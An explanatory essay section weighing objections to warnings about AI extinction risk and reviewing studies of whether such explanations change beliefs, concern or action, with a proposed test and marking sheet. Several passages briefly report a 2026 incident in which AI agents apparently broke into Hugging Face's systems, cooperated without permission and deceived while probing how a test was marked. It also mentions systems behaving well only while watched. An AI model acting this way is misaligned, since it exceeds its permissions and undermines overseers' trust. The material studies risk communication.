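Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell (not Melanie Mitchell) wrote a well-known 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. They answered the open letter in a statement from Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR, 2023). The statement objects that the letter addressed none of the harms AI was already causing: companies exploiting workers and taking other people's data, the spread of faked media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. It also argues that talk of "powerful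 digital minds" shifts responsibility from the companies to their machines. Margaret Mitchell told Reuters (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*) that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have".

According to Swoboda and colleagues' summary, an editorial in *Nature* that June added two charges. The first is that talk of doomsday encourages countries to race for AI, which brings AI companies investment and weakens calls to regulate them. The second is that it lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. Thorstad, whose doubts about power-seeking appeared in the section on the off switch, thinks companies use the subject to look responsible and politicians use it to avoid explaining why they have done so little about existing problems.

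The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* gives a grimmer example than biased software. It cites a 2024 report by the journalist Yuval Abraham that the Israeli army used an AI tool called Lavender to draw up lists of people to kill in Gaza, and other software to track them to their family homes. By his account, these systems did what their users wanted, and nobody had lost control of them.

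The objection that warning about advanced AI distracts from present harms is serious and doesn't rest on a misunderstanding. Victims of present harms can describe what happened to them, and a government could act on many of these harms this year. If a regulator with ten inspectors assigns three to superintelligence, only seven are left for surveillance and fraud.

### The distraction argument in premises

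Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument like this:

1. Talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, it helps technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for regulating themselves, it lets companies turn public discussion toward the future, and it leads politicians to concentrate on future AI.
2. If it has those effects, it distracts from the harms AI causes today.

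The objection's conclusion is that warning about advanced AI distracts from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence for most of its first premise. The last column of the table below lists the replies a critic could still make.

| Supposed effect | Their reply | What a critic could still say |
|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | ChatGPT explains the boom more simply | The warnings could have added to it |
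| Executives dominate | They already had power, and executives in other industries, such as tobacco, usually play risks down | Many other people signed the 2023 statement, but journalists may still listen mainly to executives |
| Companies talk about the future | They react to present scandals, as when Google took an image generator offline in 2024 | Embarrassment over one product says little about what companies tell lawmakers |
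| Politicians concentrate on the future | In 2024 California's governor signed bills on faked content and vetoed one on catastrophic risk | One governor's choices may not be typical |

They also doubt the second premise, because attention isn't always fixed, and worry about one danger of AI can make people look harder at others. But they accept that some distraction may occur. For example, someone worried about bias might spend money cleaning up training data, which someone worried about extinction might think useless.

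One of the seven authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the open letter, so there is good reason to check their examples. They cite President Biden's executive order on AI, which covered bias, fraud and lost jobs, as a sign that leaders hadn't forgotten present harms, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. On the other side, Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) argues that researchers and policymakers should spend most of their time on more urgent risks, and discloses that Meta is a donor.

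### What the warnings do to readers

If the distraction argument is right about ordinary people, reading about extinction should make them worry less about bias or lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people recruited through Prolific (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). Most participants were American, and 1,500 were British.

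One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read five about AI's present harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they differed in content more than in tone. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how much each would matter if it happened.

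The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows how the headlines changed ratings of present harms, compared with reading nothing. If the headlines had distracted people from these harms, the numbers should be negative.

| Rating of present harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
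|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact (1–10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the first figure, +0.18, is clearly different from zero once Hoes and Gilardi correct for the number of tests they ran. The −0.42 is what a critic would have predicted, but it narrowly missed the usual significance threshold and didn't reappear when they repeated the test with more people.

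Participants thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and that the present harms were more likely. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd if they were picturing extinction. Hoes doesn't seem to have wanted to clear the warnings of blame, since *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes a post in which she calls the extinction scenario "sci-fi doom".

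The paper's title is still stronger than its evidence. A person can rate both kinds of harm nine out of ten, so ratings don't show whether one displaces the other when a newspaper editor has to choose what goes on the front page. Participants also read five headlines once, which is very different from reading about extinction for three years. Hoes is more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she says that discussing long-term risks doesn't "automatically" make people less alert to present problems.

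### Funding, lobbying and lawmakers' time

Gebru and Thorstad's complaint is mostly about institutions, so an experiment on readers can't test it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on humanlike AI, concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's results are evidence against a simple distraction effect in individuals but don't settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

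The evidence on institutions is weaker. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis which found that Google searches about AI ethics had grown or held steady while extinction was in the news, and that organisations working on present harms were still receiving grants. The British government's AI Safety Summit that year did emphasise existential risk, but Swoboda and colleagues think this was natural for an international meeting, just as a climate summit spends more time on global warming than on local air pollution.

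Growing attention to present harms doesn't settle whether the warnings distract from them, because it might have grown faster without the warnings. Suppose that a parliament used to spend 10 hours a year on AI, all on present harms, and now spends 100 hours, 40 of them on extinction. Time on present harms has risen from 10 hours to 60. If ChatGPT alone would have raised it to 80, the warnings have reduced the time on present harms by 20 hours. If ChatGPT alone would have raised it to only 50, the warnings have increased it by 10. Nobody can observe what the parliament would have done without the warnings, so both sides can cite the same record.

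The effect of lobbying is no easier to measure. The New Republic's *Someone Should Maybe Do Something About the AI Apocalypse, Right?* says that the AI industry has spent tens of millions of dollars on politics, but that total doesn't show whether the money made lawmakers think about the distant future or just made them regulate less. So the claim that warnings have pulled institutions away from present harms is plausible but unproven.

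*Nature and the machines*, a reply to the *Nature* editorial, accuses the journal of ignoring the consequences of being wrong. If the risk is real and people stop discussing it, they could lose everything. A critic can answer that neglecting present harms also has consequences, and that these are certain. How the two compare depends on how likely the catastrophe is. So a dispute about distraction often becomes a dispute about the warning's premises, because hardly anyone would call a warning a distraction if they thought it was probably true and that people could act on it.

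### Whether the warnings are advertising

Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) goes beyond the suspicion that the warnings are advertising and treats them as a pitch for enormous investment. There is some precedent for this in OpenAI's decision in 2019 to hold back GPT-2, a much weaker ancestor of today's chatbots, because it was supposedly too dangerous to release. The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* notes that OpenAI eventually released it, and that the only result was more curiosity about OpenAI.

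Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that such stories are "clearly false". The blogger points out that the researchers in the latest AI Impacts survey were mostly academics, and that 72 per cent of them wanted more priority for safety research. Dario Amodei was discussing the danger with Yudkowsky in 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed. Coxon is also one of several people who have left AI companies to give their warnings, in some cases giving up shares worth millions. (Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* observes that whistleblowers can gain podcast appearances, book deals and jobs, though it doesn't think this invalidates what they say.)

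This is good evidence that many of the warnings are sincere, but much weaker evidence that they don't help sales. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that a warning can be both alarmist and advertising, whether or not the speaker intends it. Alexander's examples don't refute this, since sincere warnings can also impress investors.

The events of 2026 can be interpreted in more than one way. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and in September it announced a wider pause. It also called for mandatory national safety rules. Meanwhile, according to Serazio, OpenAI and Anthropic were considering selling shares to the public at valuations of around $1 trillion, and The New Republic gives a projected valuation of $2 trillion for Anthropic.

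One reading is that these companies mean what they say, because a pause gives rivals time to catch up. Big Technology notes that politicians were using the warnings to call for hearings and a halt to new data centres, so if this is marketing, "it's a massive failure". The other reading is that OpenAI paused because its agents had attacked outside systems, much as a carmaker stops the line to fix faulty brakes. If so, the pauses show that OpenAI took those faults seriously, but not that it expects extinction, and the planned valuations suggest that investors weren't deterred.

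Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* reports another suspicion, that the companies want to slow down because the race is costing them too much. If critics treat warnings as marketing and pauses as a way to save money, nothing the companies do could count against the charge of self-interest. Defenders can make the same mistake by treating every pause as proof of sincerity and every new model as proof of competitive pressure. A company accepting a rule that hurt it more than its rivals would be better evidence of sincerity.

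Sincere companies can still benefit from regulation. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture", which means shaping rules to suit itself. If a safety test costs $10 million, a company with revenue of $20 billion could easily afford it, but a start-up with revenue of $20 million would have to spend half of that. This is a reason to look closely at who writes the test and whom it applies to. It doesn't prove that the test is a bad idea, since drug trials also favour large companies and few people want to abolish them.

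None of this shows whether the five premises are true. Someone who sells fire extinguishers has a reason to make you fear fires, but your house may still be a fire hazard. People who say there is little to worry about may also have a financial motive, and that doesn't show whether they are right. Alexander notes that LeCun, who says he isn't worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

### Whether people are the real danger

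Some listeners think that the warnings blame the wrong party. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, argue that, historically, the greatest risks have come from the people who control a technology. Swoboda and colleagues call a stronger version of this the argument from human frailty. By frailty they mean ordinary limitations such as carelessness, ignorance and selfishness, in the people who design, use or regulate AI. Its premises are roughly these:

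1. AI can threaten humanity's existence only in combination with human frailty.
2. If so, people can reduce the risk by reducing the frailty.
3. They have good reasons to do that anyway.
4. If they can reduce the risk this way, and have other reasons to, there is little need to spend much on scenarios in which AI takes over.

Swoboda and colleagues say that the first premise may be false, because many researchers could each act sensibly and still together produce something dangerous. A defender can reply that failing to coordinate is also a frailty. But if every mistake counts as frailty, the premise is true of any harm from any technology, so it doesn't help anyone decide how to prevent a particular one.

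Swoboda and colleagues object most to the last step. To know which kinds of carelessness matter, people may have to study how an AI system could get out of control. In the Hugging Face attack, for example, letting the test continue after the alert on 27 June was a human error. But someone who had never considered that agents might cooperate without permission would have had little reason to think the alert important. Swoboda and colleagues also doubt that people can overcome their limitations well enough, and think people may get only one chance with superintelligence.

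That last point depends on the premises about power and correction, so it won't persuade a listener who rejects them. The frailty argument is also right about a lot, and it fails only as a reason to ignore the danger from misaligned AI. Safer procedures would have prevented much of the harm in 2026, and a general with an obedient AI system can kill people without any misalignment.

### What an explainer can concede

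Someone explaining the risk can agree that present harms are real and better documented than the risk of extinction, that companies may profit from the warnings, and that funding work on one problem sometimes takes money from another. All of this is consistent with the five premises. The premises also don't imply that preventing extinction should take priority, which depends on how much good each kind of work would do.

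Some organisations that work on present harms already accept part of the argument. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) takes long-term risks seriously but objects to making AGI the sole focus while existing models urgently need governing. Brauner and Chan, who warn of extinction, argue in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that addressing AI's current problems could help to prevent it. DAIR wants companies to disclose how they build their systems and to answer for what those systems do, and someone worried about superintelligence would have good reasons to want both.

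The two concerns also overlap more than they did in 2023. Narayanan's tweet listed information security among the present harms that the open letter was distracting people from. OpenAI's agents caused that kind of harm when they broke into Hugging Face three years later, and people worried about loss of control cited the same event. The Nation, which published the article about Lavender, also published *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, which called for aggressive regulation in response to the summer's incidents.

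Sometimes the listener is right that the warning distracts from present harms. If a town council has one evening to decide whether the police may use face recognition, a speaker who uses it to talk about superintelligence is distracting the council from the people whose faces the cameras would scan.

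## Testing whether an explanation worked

An explanation of AI risk can change how well a listener understands the argument, how likely they think a catastrophe is, how worried they feel, or what they do. Any of these can change without the others. An engineer might restate all five premises perfectly and still put the risk at 1 per cent, while her neighbour might sign a petition because he dislikes technology companies.

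By the standard in the first section, an explanation works if the listener can state both the argument and the best objection to it. The tests below instead measured belief, concern or willingness to act, often because the people who ran them wanted the public to worry more or to campaign.

### Changes in belief

AI Impacts tested its ten arguments for existential risk on about 570 Americans in four polls, with 500 people in the main one. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* (2024) calls the project "small and scrappy". Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment. They then read one argument, rated how compelling it was, and estimated the chance again.

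In the main poll, 65 per cent gave the same estimate twice, 20 per cent raised it and 15 per cent lowered it. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points. If those shares cover all 500 people, about 100 raised their estimate and 75 lowered it. If each of those 175 people had been equally likely to move in either direction, a split at least that uneven would occur about 7 per cent of the time, so the arguments may have had a small effect or none.

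Some participants read an eleventh text as a control. AI Impacts introduced it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but the text argued only that AI might contribute a great deal to music production. It ranked third highest for being compelling and third lowest for raising estimates. A listener may therefore call an argument compelling without having followed it, or even noticed what it was about.

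The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising readers' estimates of the risk. The most effective arguments were about people with too much power, dangerous inventions, and events that move too fast. Arguments about AI agents with their own aims came next. But each text had only about 45 readers in the main poll, so much of this ranking could be due to chance.

The answer format also affected people's estimates. Starting estimates were lower when people clicked on a range than when they typed a number or moved a slider, perhaps because a button marked "<1%" made a low answer seem reasonable. Rethink Priorities found something similar in Britain in 2024. When it asked people to write down the three most likely causes of human extinction, about 9 per cent mentioned AI, compared with about 17 per cent who picked it from a list of causes in an earlier YouGov poll.

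A public event at Harvard in March 2026 seems to have changed beliefs more. Nate Soares spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes, both raising counterarguments and drawing out his case, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent among the 89 people who answered both surveys. Of these, 29 raised their estimates, 6 lowered theirs and 54 did not change them.

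| How much they had heard before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The remaining person had heard nothing. The last row depends on only two people, who lowered their estimates. They might have done so because of Kestin's suggestion that models trained on human writing may be better at interpreting human values, or for other reasons.

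The survey had no control group, and everyone had chosen to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title. About half of the roughly 180 attendees are missing from the results. Soares co-wrote both the book and the paper that reports the survey. People who had just listened to him for an hour may have felt some pressure to give a higher number, even anonymously.

The audience also became more confident, especially people who had heard only a little about the subject before. Kestin and Soares note that people who raised their estimates tended to become more confident, and they see this as a sign that beliefs had really changed. They may be right, but greater confidence isn't a sign of understanding, since a newcomer who spends an hour on a question that divides experts could reasonably leave less sure of the answer than before.

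### Changes in concern

Wilson, in *Effective AI Outreach*, found a much larger effect by asking people whether a text had changed their views. He gave each of 100 people in the United States one of four short explanations, which took about three minutes on average. Afterwards, 79 per cent said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks, whereas only 20 per cent of AI Impacts' main sample had raised their estimates.

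Concern and belief are different, so both figures could be right. But Wilson's question offered three ways to say "more concerned" and only one to say "less concerned". He also had no control text, and given the music result, readers of an irrelevant article might also have said that it worried them. Twenty of his participants were friends and family, and he wants to build a mass movement for AI safety.

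A story about gradually losing control of AI did best of Wilson's four texts, and the expert-opinion text came second, though the differences could be due to chance. Field's small reading trial, unlike Wilson's test, compared answers before and after reading, and it found no clear change in concern.

Focus groups can reveal why people react as they do. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds held in July and August with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial to show how they feel about what they are hearing.

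The first script's reason to worry about catastrophe was that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with the story of OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard the story, and many were horrified. They found future catastrophes plausible, whereas participants in the first round had seen them as conjecture.

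Engagious attributes the difference to the story, and it may be right. But it also changed other parts of the script. It replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising, and added an acknowledgement that the risks sound like science fiction. Participants responded by mentioning *Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and several other films. Nobody in the second round heard the old script, so we can't tell how much each change contributed.

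The last group also met on 20 August, six days before the two detailed reports on the attack came out, so participants were reacting to an early account in which a model had escaped, hacked others and engaged in deception. The later reports described agents that were mainly trying to find out how a test was marked, which might have frightened participants less. The attack supports only parts of the five premises. A participant who found catastrophe more plausible afterwards may have understood which parts it supports, or may just have been shocked.

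Engagious doesn't say who paid for the research or how many people took part. On its *Swing Voter Project* page, it describes itself as a leader in testing and refining "business and issue-advocacy messaging". The script ended with six policy recommendations, including government safety tests and stronger export controls on chips, so the client may have been campaigning for them, though that is a guess. Engagious also tested an opposing script that promised miraculous gains in health and food production, but participants didn't believe it. That script is much easier to argue against than a sceptic's view that developers will find faults while they are small.

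In the first round, participants favoured the six policies whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe.

### Willingness to act

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports the most discouraging result for anyone trying to start a campaign. It tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. The messages about jobs did best, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk came last.

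In each of 15 questions, participants saw four of the messages and picked the most and the least compelling. The aim was to find out what would make people take action, such as signing a petition, but the test didn't include a petition to sign or measure participants' opinions before and after they read the messages.

A test that asks people which of two messages they prefer can rank messages but can't show how well any of them works. Suppose a message about jobs would lead 12 people in 100 to write to their representative and a message about extinction would lead 11. If people consistently prefer the jobs message, the extinction message loses every comparison despite being nearly as effective. The ranking would be the same if the numbers were 12 and 0, or if neither message would get anyone to write.

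A single bad message can also pull down a theme's average. Mental health did poorly largely because of one sentence, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without it, the theme's average was neutral. Each theme had only three messages, so the people who wrote them had a lot of influence on the result.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that extinction messages fail because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't connect the danger to their own lives. They acknowledge that nobody has tested these explanations directly for AI. In their focus groups, people who cared deeply about jobs rarely thought of political action, because they felt it was up to them to retrain. The theme people choose as most compelling may therefore not be the one that gets them to attend a protest.

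Two of the four authors work at the Seismic Foundation, and the paper's stated purpose is to mobilise the public. They think existential risk is real, and they plan to use familiar harms to build support for rules, such as independent audits, that might also help prevent a catastrophe. This is a legitimate campaign strategy, but signing a petition about jobs doesn't mean that a listener has understood anything about superintelligence.

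The campaigning research group Social Change Lab came closer to measuring action in a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults in March 2026. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an online post by a technology founder, reports how willing participants were to act after reading about different harms. Environmental damage scored 100, jobs 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. Because the top score is exactly 100, the scores are probably relative to it, and the 14 probably doesn't mean 14 per cent of people. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, but that figure combines people who had read about different harms.

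In both this trial and the American test, warning about extinction was a poor way to get people to act. Jobs came first in the American test but scored in the middle here, perhaps partly because the American test had no theme about the environment to compete with jobs.

Second-hand figures like these need checking. According to the same post, the Seismic Foundation found that concern about losing control of AI had fallen from 67 to 36 per cent in two years. But Trippenbach and colleagues cite Seismic's survey, among others, for the claim that such concern was steady at around 60 per cent. The Lab also has its own interests. Its funding proposal for experiments of this kind, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, promises evidence that AI safety campaigners and their funders can use immediately.

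### Why the results seem to disagree

| Test | Audience | Main outcome | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | About 570 Americans | Belief | Their earlier estimates, and a text about music |
| Harvard event | 89 people who chose to attend | Belief | Their earlier estimates |
| Wilson | 100 people in the US, some of them friends and family | Change in concern, by their own account | Three other explanations |
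| Engagious | Conservatives and liberals in focus groups | Reactions to a script | An earlier script |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | 1,063 Americans | Preference between messages | Other messages |
| Social Change Lab | 3,467 British adults | Willingness to act | Texts about other harms |

The extinction argument seemed persuasive at Harvard but came last with the American survey panel. These results don't conflict, because someone can become more convinced that AI might kill everyone and still be more willing to write to a senator about jobs. The audiences also differed greatly, since the people at Harvard had come to an evening event to hear about extinction while the panel was filling in an online survey. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines about extinction likewise changed what readers thought AI could do, but that is little evidence of whether they would join a campaign.

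The results on expert opinion are harder to reconcile. The appeal to experts did worst of the arguments AI Impacts tested, but second best of Wilson's four. Engagious found it fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. The two small studies may have been noisy. Who the experts are probably matters too. A survey of researchers and a warning from Elon Musk are both appeals to authority, but a listener might trust only one of them.

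The dates of the tests explain some of the rest. AI Impacts ran its polls in 2024, before anyone could tell participants about AI agents breaking into another company. If explainers now have better examples, older tests may underestimate how effective an explanation can be.

None of the six asked people to restate the argument. AI Impacts did ask whether they understood it, but people can be sure they understood something when they didn't.

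### When objections lower belief

In AI Impacts' early results, participants surprisingly often said that an argument was fairly compelling and then lowered their estimate of the risk. In those rounds, a list of counterarguments appeared under each argument. Of 40 people, 21 lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 didn't change them. If the 28 who changed their estimates had been equally likely to raise or lower them, a split at least that uneven would occur about once in 80 tries. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, estimates went up overall.

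AI Impacts didn't randomly choose who got counterarguments within a single round, so another difference between the rounds could explain the result. But it wouldn't be surprising if objections made people less worried.

Leaving out the objections might persuade more people, which is awkward for an honest explainer who thinks the danger is serious. Some would defend the omission with an imperfect analogy to a fire warden, who doesn't stop to list the reasons an alarm might be false. The warden has usually seen smoke, but people disagree about whether there is comparable evidence of danger from AI.

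An explanation can work even if it lowers someone's estimate of the risk. Suppose a man starts at 26 per cent because he has seen a lot of films. He hears the argument and its best objection, decides that developers would probably catch the problem in time, and ends at 10 per cent. The explanation has worked, and he can say exactly what would make him change his mind again. If a woman makes the same change because she saw the word "counterarguments" and assumed that somebody had settled the matter, the explanation hasn't worked. A poll that records only percentages would not distinguish the two cases.

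The music result makes the second case quite likely. If readers give credit to almost anything labelled as an argument, they may do the same for anything labelled as a counterargument. Researchers could test this by giving one group a serious objection and another an irrelevant one. If both objections lowered belief equally, readers would be responding to the label.

The way an explainer presents objections may also matter. At Harvard, the average estimate rose even though Kestin raised counterarguments, but Soares was there to answer them, whereas AI Impacts' readers saw the counterarguments last. An explainer who always ends with a reply to the objection gives one side the last word. It would be fairer to say what the reply leaves unsettled, or to let the sceptic speak last half the time.

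Including the objection also makes practical sense, because listeners will probably hear it from someone else eventually and may then wonder why the explainer never mentioned it.

### A small test of understanding

A teacher or a campaign group could run a better test without much money:

1. Write three texts of about 400 words. The first explains the five premises with examples. The second explains them more briefly and adds the best objection and a reply. The third describes how musicians use AI and says nothing about risk.
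2. Ask people how much they have heard about the subject, then give each person one of the texts at random.
3. Take the text away and ask two questions. "Why do some people think advanced AI could lead to catastrophe? Answer in words they would accept." "What is the best reason to doubt this? Answer in words a doubter would accept."
4. Ask how likely they think a catastrophe is and how worried they are. Then offer them a petition for stricter rules on AI and a petition against, and let them sign either or neither.
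5. Have two people mark the written answers without knowing which text each person read. One marker should think the risk is serious, and the other should doubt it.
6. Repeat the questions a month later.

Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, so a difference between them is unlikely to come from who chose to attend. Responses after the music text show how much people could explain without help. Offering both petitions lets us measure action without assuming that a good explanation has to produce campaigners. The month's delay tests whether effects fade, as they did in the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

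The marks should be the main result. Hou and colleagues used reading quizzes to exclude anyone who got fewer than 7 of 9 answers right, which made sense because they were studying opinions. Here, excluding people who misunderstood would hide the failures the test is meant to find. It is also best to run the test in person or have people answer aloud, since someone at home could ask a chatbot to write the answers.

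The number of people needed depends on the size of the difference. Suppose that 20 per cent of those who read the first text can state both the argument and a good objection, and that 40 per cent of those who read the second can. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference between shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ at the usual significance threshold, each group needs roughly

7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

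people. With 0.2 and 0.4 this comes to 7.84 × 0.40 / 0.04, or about 80 in each group and 240 in all.

Detecting a small change in belief takes far more people. If estimates typically vary by 15 points around their average (the standard deviation), a study would need about 2,100 people per group to detect a difference of 1.3 points, like the one in AI Impacts' main poll. A class or local group can therefore test whether people understood an explanation, but probably can't tell whether it shifted their beliefs slightly.

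### Marking the answers

The following answer is invented. Imagine that it comes from someone who read the second text:

"Companies are making AI that'll be better than us at nearly everything, and they'll let it work by itself. They train it instead of programming it, so it might want something a bit different from what they meant. And if it's that much cleverer, it would get its way, even if it isn't evil. The best reason to doubt it is that they'd test it first and the faults would show up while it was still weak, so the whole thing is just hype."

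| What earns a mark | Sample answer | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: AI will plan and act better than people in most fields | "better than us at nearly everything" | 1 |
| Agency: some systems will pursue goals with little supervision | "get on with things by itself" | 1 |
| Mismatch: their goals will differ from what people want | "something a bit different from what they meant" | 1 |
| Power: greater capability will let them prevail | "it would get its way" | 1 |
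| No correction in time: people won't fix the problem before it is too late | Missing | 0 |
| The objection disputes a step the argument needs | It disputes the fifth | 1 |
| The objection comes with a reason | Faults would appear while the system was weak | 1 |
| A sceptic would accept the wording | "just hype" goes too far | 0 |
| Subtract a mark for each claim that AI must be evil, conscious or a robot, that doom is certain, or that experts agree | None | 0 |

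The answer gets 4 out of 5 for the argument and 2 out of 3 for the objection. Those scores would be reasonable pass marks, with both required so that nobody can pass by explaining only one side well. The marks don't depend on whether the person agrees with the argument.

The two markers might disagree about "just hype". The sceptical marker would probably refuse the mark, because someone can expect testing to work and still think the problem deserves serious research. If the markers often disagree, the sheet needs clearer rules, and they should try the sheet on a few practice answers before the real test.

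The missing fifth premise is a bigger problem, because the objection disputes it. This person knows that developers would test the system but may not know why anyone expects the tests to miss faults. The explainer could ask, "Why might the faults not show up in time?" A good answer would be that a system might behave well while people are watching, or that some faults might appear only once it is in use. If most readers can't answer, the explainer should rewrite that part and try it on new people.
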